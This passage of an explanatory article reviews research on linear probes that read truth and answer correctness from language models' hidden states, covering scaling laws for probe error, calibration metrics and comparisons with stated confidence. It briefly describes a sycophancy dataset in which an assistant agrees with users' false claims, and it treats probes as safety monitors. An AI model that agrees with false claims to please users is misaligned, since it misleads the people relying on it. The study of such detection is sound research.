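# Model size and the linear readability of truth and correctness in language models

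## The signals being compared and how they are scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. While it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers that never appear in its output. A very simple classifier fitted to those numbers can often separate true statements from false ones and predict whether the model's own answer to a question is right. Users can also ask the model how sure it is. Both signals tend to change as models grow, but it is much less clear that they change together. If the internal signal improved faster than the stated confidence, large models would contain better warnings of their own mistakes than users get by asking.

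### Hidden states and model size

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, and every later layer updates that vector using the text before the token. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. A model with 28 layers above the embedding yields 29 hidden states per token. In the three models probed in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), each hidden state has 4,096 or 2,880 entries, depending on the model.

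Most researchers use the hidden state of a token near the end of the text, because it can draw on everything before it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used the punctuation mark that closes a statement. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used the last token of a question, before the model had generated any of its answer.

Size means the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts, so a "7B" model has seven billion. Models of different sizes usually differ in their training data too. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that developers with more computing power should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Developers have not followed that rule closely, and they often use the same amount of data for every model in a family. According to *training tokens per parameter*, a table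 from the research group Epoch AI, the 7B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 2 both trained on 2 trillion tokens, while the 70B version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion a year later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Comparing a small old model with a large new one therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of data. The cleanest comparisons are between models in the same family. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from Anthropic by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), used models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens.

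Even in such a family, larger models know more facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models with known parameter counts 1,400 factual questions of graded obscurity. Across 93 of them, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Newer models of a given size did no better than older ones, although smaller models do get better at reasoning over time. The amount of data on a topic also matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Model size and the amount of literature on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall quality.

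A probe cannot detect whether a statement is true if the model never learned the relevant fact, so a probe may do better on a larger model only because that model has learned more facts. Marks and Tegmark tried to limit this problem by using simple statements that their models very likely understood, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

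where h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each entry of h), b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers collect hidden states with known labels, fit w and b to some of them, and test the probe on the rest. The language model itself stays fixed throughout. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, the label is whether an answer is correct, and every layer gets its own probe. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a given h lies along it.

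There is a cheaper way to find such a direction, which needs no optimisation at all. Average the hidden states of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

w = μ_true − μ_false.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues then score a new hidden state h as (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is a position on a line, though a further step could convert it into a probability.

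Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting w and b, can give a different direction from the difference of means. If statements differ in truth and also in some other property, and the directions for the two properties are not at right angles, logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference. The difference of means does not tilt in this way. Marks and Tegmark point out that the tilted w may separate true from false statements well and still be a poor estimate of the direction along which the model represents truth. In the larger models they tested, the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well, so the choice matters mainly for experiments that push hidden states along w to see whether the output changes.

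The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more flexible classifier could compute part of the answer itself, which would leave it unclear how much the hidden state already contained. The restriction also seems to do little harm to performance. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports that linear probes did better than the non-linear ones it tested, and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* found no difference in performance between two-layer networks and linear probes.

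A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be picking up something that only correlates with the label. For example, questions about famous people are easier than questions about obscure ones, and the wording alone can reveal which kind a question is. A surface baseline, which is a classifier given only the words, helps check for this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses one built from weighted word counts of the prompt. If such a baseline does as well as the probe, the probe is weak evidence that the hidden state contains anything beyond surface cues.

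### True statements and right answers

Probes in this literature predict two different labels that are easy to confuse. A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true. For example, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false regardless of which model is probed. Marks and Tegmark limit truth to declarative statements like this and explicitly exclude question answering, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value under their definition.

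A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is, or will be, right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write this label as Correct(x, M(x)), where x is the question and M(x) is model M's answer. The label may change when a different model answers the same question. For example, one of their questions asks which country Hungerford is in, and a model that has never learned this will probably get it wrong while another gets it right.

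Researchers can use the same labeled set of true and false statements for every model in a family, but they have to label correctness separately for each model. Larger models usually answer a higher proportion of questions correctly, so their mistakes differ from those of smaller models and may be subtler.

Unlike a truth probe, a correctness probe may have learned only which questions are hard in general, and nothing about the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern about their own trained predictor. To test it, they took two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data and looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly, because general difficulty cannot fully explain those results. They found that a small part of what the predictor had learned was specific to the model.

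### Where each signal comes from

The internal signals come from probes, which compute a score from a hidden state without requiring the model to output a confidence estimate. The other signals come from later in the process that turns hidden states into behaviour.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is the signal most similar to a correctness probe. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output head to the model and trained it to estimate, from the question alone, how likely the model was to answer correctly. For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled as known and 10 labeled as unknown. The head reads the hidden state at the final token, as a probe would, but the training adjusted the whole model along with the head. P(IK) therefore measures how well a model can learn to predict its own correctness,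 rather than how well a probe could predict it from the model without that training.

P(True) comes from the model's output. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, usually one that the same model has just produced, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the "True" option as its next token. It concerns whether the answer is correct, which is a fact about the world even when the model wrote the answer. Not all papers use the name this way. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, the prompt labelled P(True) shows no answer and asks whether the model is able to answer the question, which makes it closer to P(IK).

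P(True) and a probe are computed in similar ways. A transformer computes its output probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, using a weighted sum for each possible token. If one counts only the two options, P(True) has the form σ(w·h), the same as a probe without its constant. The model learned its weights by predicting text, while a researcher chose the probe's weights and layer to predict the label well, so it would not be surprising if the probe did better.

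Verbalised confidence is the confidence that a model states in writing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked for a figure from 0 to 100%. Ghosh and colleagues used that scale and also five labels running from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA. In addition, they let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. Some prompts ask for the confidence before the answer, and others ask for it afterwards, when the model has more information. P(True) and verbalised confidence are both stated signals, since each depends on asking the model about its answer.

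Agreement among sampled answers is a behavioural signal that doesn't require asking the model how confident it is. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and compares the answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of samples that match the most common answer, so four matching answers out of five give 0.8. A related measure, semantic entropy, is higher when the sampled answers differ more in meaning. Both measures require several answers to each question instead of one.

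### Discrimination and calibration

A good confidence score should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this property, called discrimination, is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For truth probes, the comparison is between a true and a false statement. "Probe error" below means 1 minus a probe's AUROC.

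A good score should also mean what it says. Of all the answers given 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. This is calibration. The 8-billion-parameter forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) fell short of it: predictions that it stated with 0.93 confidence came true 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such gaps. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

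ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

Researchers choose the number of bins, and their choice can change the ECE. On one set of 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found an ECE of 0.050 for their internal probe with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It does not require binning, and lower scores are better. A constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

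A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and states 70% confidence every time. All ten answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. But the confidence scores don't help find the three mistakes. All 21 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the model gives 40% to each right answer and 20% to each wrong one. It ranks all 21 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1, but is badly underconfident about its right answers.

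| Confidence in the 7 right / 3 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.264 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The constant score beats the perfect ranking on ECE and even on the Brier score. But the perfect ranking is easily repaired by relabelling 0.4 as 1 and 0.2 as 0, which produces the last row, while no relabelling can make a constant score separate anything. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the constant score as their reason for reporting AUROC beside ECE. Ghosh and colleagues found the problem in practice, where verbalised confidence had a low ECE because it clustered near the average accuracy.

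Rescaling scores while keeping their order can lower ECE but cannot change AUROC, which depends only on order. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the verbalised confidence of four models had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. Such a rescaling reduced this to between 0.005 and 0.032, while AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.60. Because AUROC depends only on order, it also suits scores that were never meant as probabilities, such as a position along a difference-of-means direction.

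### What a fair comparison across sizes needs

Internal and stated signals improve at the same rate if each increase in model size, such as a tenfold increase in parameters, improves both by the same amount. Testing this requires scoring both signals on the same questions, with the same metric, at several model sizes.

The signals have to be compared on the same questions because some questions are much easier to judge than others. If a truth probe reaches 0.95 on statements about cities and P(True) reaches 0.75 on competition mathematics, the tests differ in subject and in label, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between internal and stated signals. Requiring the same questions can leave less data. Ghosh and colleagues planned 30 combinations of model and task, but only 10 contributed to the 842 test questions on which all three of their signals were available.

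The signals must be scored with the same metric because metrics respond differently to growth in model size. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy, a, has a Brier score of a(1 − a). If accuracy climbs from 50% to 90% as models grow, that score improves from 0.25 to 0.09 with no gain in discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues met the reverse case in a programming test, where the smallest models were wrong so consistently that a low Brier score was very easy to achieve. AUROC is safer here, but it has a ceiling. Rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and from 0.60 to 0.65 are both 0.05 points, but the first halves the gap to a perfect score and the second cuts it by an eighth. Two signals can therefore appear to improve at the same rate on one scale and at different rates on the other.

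Comparing two model sizes can show a difference, but not whether a trend is steady, levels off or depends on one unusual model. A claim about how fast a signal changes with size needs at least about three or four models from one family, with the same training data and the same post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining).

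## Probes that separate true statements from false ones in models of different sizes

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested whether a probe trained on one kind of statement would work on another kind, and whether the answer changed with model size. They used three models from one family, the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2.

"The Geometry of Truth" introduces small datasets, each limited to one topic and one sentence template. One set places cities in countries, another translates Spanish words, and a third compares two numbers. Further sets insert "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or". Statements within a set differ in little besides their truth, but the sets differ a great deal from one another. The paper also tests its probes on three messier collections from earlier work, which include statements of doubtful truth value such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable".

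Probes transferred between datasets better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, every type of probe trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, although the two datasets differ in topic and template. Larger models' greater factual knowledge would not by itself make a direction learned from number comparisons separate correct translations from incorrect ones.

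Marks and Tegmark plotted the models' hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" was the opposite of the direction for "smaller than". In the 70B model, the two directions agreed. They interpret this to mean that larger models represent more abstract properties. A smaller model might represent something like close association, such as that between Beijing and China. Close association goes with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in statements like "Beijing is not in China", so a probe that relies on it will fail on negated statements.

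A truth probe might also only detect likely text. For the affirmative statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70B model gave to the text. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" a model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. To test this directly, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 passages that had nothing to do with facts and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on datasets where true text was also likely text but worse than chance on some where it was not, so the truth probes must have used something besides probability.

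They also checked whether the directions affect the model's output. They gave the model labelled examples followed by a new statement, shifted the hidden states along a probe's direction, and measured how far the model's preference between the words "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. For a logistic regression probe trained on city statements, the effect of pushing false statements towards true rose from 0.13 in the 13B model to 0.55 in the 70B model, and the effect of pushing true statements towards false rose from 0.19 to 0.99. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and 0.90 in the 13B model, and 0.58 and 0.89 in the 70B model. It is therefore hard to conclude that larger models rely more on the truth direction, since logistic regression may just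 have estimated that direction better in the 70B model.

### Negation, layers and harder statements

Negation is a useful test because it changes the sentence without changing the facts a model needs to know. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including animal classes, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on the negated statements was above 0.5.

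| Models | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The trend is clear, but size is only one possible cause. Llama 3.1 is a later generation that was trained on far more text, and its 8B model matched the older 13B one. The criterion is also lenient, since an AUROC of 0.55 counts as much as a perfect score. The study gives good evidence that the result depends more on the model than on the type of probe, since four kinds of probe performed almost identically from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. The probes also need a trained model to find a truth direction. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, AUROC on statements about animals dropped from 1.0 to between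 0.50 and 0.58.

The choice of layer is a further complication. Bao and colleagues probed each model at a single layer, the 12th or 13th in the smaller models and the 33rd in the 70B ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 it ranked the negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Layer 12 fell in the transition, where a direction that flips under negation and one that does not each explained about a third of the truth-related variation.

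Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama-2-13B. The directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. The complete failure in Llama-2-7B could therefore mean that the model never forms a direction that covers both kinds of statement, or that it forms one later than the layer Bao and colleagues read. A comparison across sizes should search for the best layer in every model, because a fixed or badly chosen layer can make a smaller model look worse than it is.

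Probes trained on simple statements also transfer poorly to more complex ones. Poulis and colleagues kept to well-known cities but made the statements harder to check, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. In the 8B model, a probe trained on this five-city task reached an AUROC of about 0.82, while a probe trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57 on the five-city task. The difficulty began with lists of three cities. With two, the model can check each city separately without counting. Similarly, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The limit appeared in all four models, but their range of 2B to 9B is too narrow to show whether a 70B model would overcome it.

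The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it produced a direction almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement. The prompt sometimes improved transfer between types of statement. For example, probes trained on two-operation arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts. Asking a model to judge a statement therefore changes its hidden states, so a probe trained on unprompted statements does not use the same internal representation as the model's stated judgement.

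### A scaling law for probe error

None of these studies covers enough model sizes to show how fast probes improve as models grow. Wu and Wei (2026) set out to measure that rate in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. Their main result uses a dataset of about 1.15 million short statements drawn from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about named entities. The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace, spouse and record label, with one template for each. Every subject appears in a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the words that make one true and the other false. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version ends in "United States Marine Corps". Each false ending is correct for some other subject in the same relation, so a probe can't succeed just by learning that certain endings are false.

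All statements about a given relation go into either the training set or the test set, so a probe trained on statements about birthplaces may be tested on statements about spouses. The test measures how well the probe transfers to new kinds of fact, as well as to new examples.

Wu and Wei probed 20 base models (models without post-training) from five families. They trained each probe three times at each of ten training set sizes, between 32 and one million labels, and scored it on 36,000 statements. One type, the last-token probe, is an ordinary linear probe on a single hidden state, taken from the layer that works best. The other, the all-layer probe, comes from Anthropic's work on detecting harmful requests. It computes a weighted sum over all layers at each token, smooths these scores along the text and uses the highest smoothed score. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B model, the all-layer probe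 has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584.

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B) to 0.056 on the largest (72B). In terms of AUROC, that is a rise from 0.82 to 0.944, and the curve appears to flatten as it approaches 1. On logarithmic axes, however, the errors of the seven models lie close to a straight line, which is the mark of a power law:

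E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions and E is the probe error with plenty of labels. The constant 0.15 is the predicted error for a 1B model. The exponent, which the authors call α, determines how fast error falls. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, so halving the error takes a model more than 20 times as large. No model was more than 0.012 away from the line. When the authors fitted other formulas that allowed the error to level off above zero, the fitted level was zero, so there is no sign of a plateau up to 72B.

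The same form fitted the other four families, with different slopes. The fourth column below gives the factor by which a tenfold increase in model size multiplies the all-layer probe's error, calculated from the fitted exponent.

| Family | Sizes | α, all-layer probe | Error after tenfold growth | α, last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, up to 9B | 0.41 | × 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, up to 31B | 0.34 | × 0.46 | 0.46 |
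| Qwen2.5 | 7, up to 72B | 0.22 | × 0.61 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, up to 32B | 0.17 | × 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, up to 14B | 0.10 | × 0.79 | 0.06 |

Some of these slopes are much less certain than others. Wu and Wei refitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models and got exponents from −0.08 to 0.57, so in one pair, probes appeared to get slightly worse with size. The slope became stable only when the models spanned about a tenfold range of sizes. OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 cover less than half of that range, and a line through two points fits perfectly whatever the true relationship is. The steeper slopes for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 are harder to explain by chance, since they exceed those of every Qwen2.5 fit over a similar range.

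Wu and Wei ran the same experiment on five other tasks, such as recognising harmful requests, and error fell with model size in every combination of task and model family. Error also fell with size in models that had been through post-training. The last-token probe had lower error on all seven instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models than on their base versions, with an exponent of 0.30 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.27 for the base models at the same number of labels.

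### How many labels a probe needs

Larger models also need fewer labels. With very few, every probe is close to guessing, which is an error of 0.5. The error then falls towards E(N), and it does so sooner on a large model. Wu and Wei describe this with a second formula:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels and B is 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The fraction at the end is the part of the distance from guessing to E(N) that remains after D labels. It starts at 1 and reaches one half when D equals B/√N.

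Take the 7B model with 10,000 labels. Its exact size is 7.62 billion parameters.

1. The error with unlimited labels is 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22) = 0.096.
2. The square root of 7.62 is 2.76, so D√N is 27,600.
3. The remaining fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 27,600) = 0.11.
4. The predicted error is 0.096 + (0.5 − 0.096) × 0.11 = 0.14, or an AUROC of 0.86.

The measured error was higher. The 7B model needed about 6,200 labels to reach an error of 0.20 and about 16,000 to reach 0.15, so its error with 10,000 labels must have been between those two values. Most of the discrepancy arises because the formula uses the same constant B for all seven models. The formula implies that the 7B model covers half the distance after about 1,230 labels, while a separate fit to its own curve gives 2,132. Using 2,132 in the same calculation gives a predicted error of 0.17, which is within the measured range. Across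 all 70 combinations of model and label count, the formula's predictions were typically off by 0.030 and at worst by 0.115.

The 7B model is an outlier, needing 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, compared with 8,500 for the 3B model, 3,700 for the 14B model and 6,800 for the 32B model. A researcher with 10,000 labels who compared only the 3B and 7B models would have concluded that truth becomes harder to read as models grow. Over the full range of sizes, it clearly becomes easier. The 0.5B model needed 310,000 labels to reach an error of 0.20, and the 72B model needed 480.

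The square root in the formula is also a convenient compromise. When a separate exponent is fitted for each family in place of 1/2, the exponents for the all-layer probe range from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. The last-token probe learns more gradually and requires an extra constant. The evidence for the law for size is stronger than the evidence for the law for labels.

Wu and Wei ran a stricter test of the size law by predicting results that weren't used to fit it. They fitted the law to the smaller models of a family and predicted the error of the next one, for both probes and all six tasks. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. However, even a poor method can get close, because neighbouring models are similar. In relative terms, the law was accurate to within 25% in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming no change from the previous model.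 The law's advantage was larger when the gap in model size was wider. When fitted only to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, it predicted the error of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for assuming no change.

### Wording and plausibility

A low probe error is only interesting if the words alone would not have given the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points: what a restricted set of simple inputs can predict, and what the full input can predict. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe covers,

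U = (probe score − simple-input score) / (full-input score − simple-input score).

The correction can change how a probe's score is interpreted. Garg trained small transformers on a statistical task with known reference points and then changed the distribution of the data. The new data were less informative, but the model still extracted about the same share of the available information. The probe's R² (the share of variation explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the best achievable score fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the gap that the probe covered went from 78% to 82%. Without the correction, the drop in R² would look like a damaged representation.

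Garg also revisited four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth, and the demographics of their users. Garg used the input text alone as a baseline and found that some of the claims hold and that the text largely explains others.

Wu and Wei found the same weakness in public datasets for AI safety. On the 14 they could score, a classifier given only which words occurred reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Minimal pairs remove much of this problem, and facts whose subject and answer share a word were also dropped. Cues remain in two of the test relations, where a classifier given a single statement reached 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on "is a subclass of". For example, "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" can be judged by its spelling.

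Surface cues such as spelling matter less for a comparison across model sizes than for a single score. Every model gets the same statements, so a baseline that uses only these cues has the same error for every model and cannot by itself explain why probe error falls with size. Larger models could still represent these cues in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

A more serious alternative is that the probes detect plausibility rather than truth. All 37 templates are affirmative, and the false endings are taken from other subjects, so they are often unlikely. For example, one false test statement gives Korean as the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar*. A model that had never encountered this title could still assign Hindi a higher probability because the title resembles Hindi. Larger models predict text more accurately, so a probe that detected plausible text would also improve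 steadily with size. Marks and Tegmark could separate truth from plausibility because, among their negated statements, true ones tended to be less plausible than false ones. Wu and Wei's truth dataset contains no negated statements, so their results leave unclear how much of the power law is due to truth and how much to plausibility.

### More knowledge or a clearer encoding

If the probes do read truth, the error could fall because larger models recognise more of the facts, because their encoding of the facts they recognise is more linear, or both.

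An invented example shows that greater knowledge alone could explain the whole improvement from the 0.5B model to the 72B model, with no change in how either encodes truth. In the example, a model recognises a share k of the statements as true or false. The probe gives high scores to the recognised true statements, low scores to the recognised false ones and the same middling score to the rest. A randomly chosen true statement then outranks a randomly chosen false one unless the model recognises neither, which happens with probability (1 − k)². These ties count as half, so the probe error is (1 − k)²/2. The 0.5B model's error of 0.18 would correspond to k = 0.40, and the 72B model's error of 0.056 to k = 0.67. An increase of that order is quite plausible, because Li found that factual accuracy climbs steadily with the logarithm of size.

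The direct way to settle this would be to ask each model whether the statements are true, then compute probe error only on the pairs it gets right. Wu and Wei do not report the 20 models' accuracy on these pairs. Several of their other results are relevant, but they support different conclusions.

One result favours the explanation that small models contain less knowledge. If they instead encoded truth non-linearly, a more flexible probe should recover what a linear one misses. Wu and Wei replaced the linear classifier in the last-token probe with a small neural network on 13 of the models, and with a million labels AUROC hardly changed (−0.001 on average). The hidden state at that position probably contains little more information about truth than the linear probe already finds.

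In small models, some of the information lies outside the single layer of the final token that the last-token probe reads. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's on the 0.5B model, but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. Large models seem to hold nearly all the useful information at one layer of the final token. This is a real gain in readability, and it may be why the last-token probe has the steeper slope in every family except Ministral-3.

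In Wu and Wei's sycophancy dataset, a user makes a claim and the assistant agrees with it. The label is whether the claim is false, so a probe still has to separate truth from falsehood. Wu and Wei kept only facts for which an instruction-tuned version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, size should make less difference on these facts, but it made more. The exponent was 0.41, and the fitted error fell from about 0.15 at 0.5B to 0.02 at 72B.

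The filter is too weak for that to be strong evidence of a clearer encoding. Only 71,708 of roughly 576,000 pairs passed, about one in eight, and a similar number would pass if a model answered "yes" to 85% of statements at random. Many of the remaining facts could therefore be ones that the smallest model guessed correctly by chance but the larger models had learned.

The earlier transfer experiments provide better evidence that the encoding changes. The number comparisons in Marks and Tegmark's study require almost no factual knowledge, but the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" still went from opposite to aligned between 13B and 70B. Such a shift would also lower the error in Wu and Wei's test, because their probes must judge relations absent from training. Most likely, knowledge and encoding both improve, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

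Model size may be a proxy for the width of the hidden state. In Qwen2.5, the hidden state grows from 896 entries at 0.5B to 8,192 at 72B, which gives a linear probe more inputs. When Wu and Wei predicted each model's truth-probe error from the other models, width was a slightly better predictor than the number of parameters. Width alone is not sufficient, since the randomly initialised 8B model that Bao and colleagues tested had hidden states of the normal width but almost no signal.

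Training matters as much as size over the ranges tested. Wu and Wei applied the last-token probe to published training checkpoints of OLMo-3 models. With a million labels, error on the 7B model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and to 0.111 in the released base model. On the 32B model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of that stage and 0.072 on release. Error on the released 7B model was thus almost as low as on the 32B model after the first stage. These results also mean that a scaling law based on parameter count alone cannot carry over from one model generation to the next. Three models from the older Qwen1.5 family, for example, had higher errors than newer models of similar size. The results don't explain why truth becomes linearly readable, which studies of smaller models during training address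 more directly.

In all seven Qwen2.5 models, truth was easier to read from an earlier layer than from the last one, which produces the output probabilities. The best layer for the last-token probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network. Using the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 at 0.5B, 0.049 at 7B and 0.018 at 72B. That gap shrank by a factor of between four and five, but the probe's overall error also fell about fourfold. Relative to the overall error, the last layer was therefore about as far behind the best layer in the largest model as in the smallest.

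## Probes that predict whether the model's own answer is right

Truth probes improve steadily as models grow, but correctness probes are harder to compare across sizes because their labels depend on whether each model's own answers are right. The proportion of answers labelled correct therefore changes with the model's accuracy. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) graded reasoning models' intermediate answers to problems. On grade-school maths problems, 64% of these answers were right for a 1.5B model and 84% for a 32B model. On AIME, a US competition exam, the share rose from 26% to 55%.

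AUROC depends on which questions a model gets wrong, but not directly on the share it gets right. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and a probe reads only their difficulty from the hidden state.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall accuracy | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% right | 50% right | 10% right | 50% | 0.86 |
| Large | 95% right | 90% right | 70% right | 85% | 0.72 |

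The probe has the same information in both cases, but its AUROC is 0.14 lower on the large model because that model's accuracy varies less with difficulty. A flat AUROC across model sizes can therefore hide an improvement in what the hidden states contain. AUROC can also rise without such an improvement, if a larger model fails only on one easily recognised type of question.

Probe accuracy is even harder to compare between models. In the example, a classifier that always predicts "right" is 50% accurate on the small model and 85% accurate on the large one.

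### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained difference-of-means probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Like P(IK), these probes use only the question. The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia. They set aside 10,000 of these questions to choose the best layer for each model, then tested the probes on other trivia questions and on five further sets. Three of the sets cover the country a city is in, a notable person's birth year, and the winner of an Olympic event. The other two are simple arithmetic problems and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps.

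The table gives the AUROC of the trivia-trained probe, followed by that of verbalised confidence on the same questions.

| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.51 |
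| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.83 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
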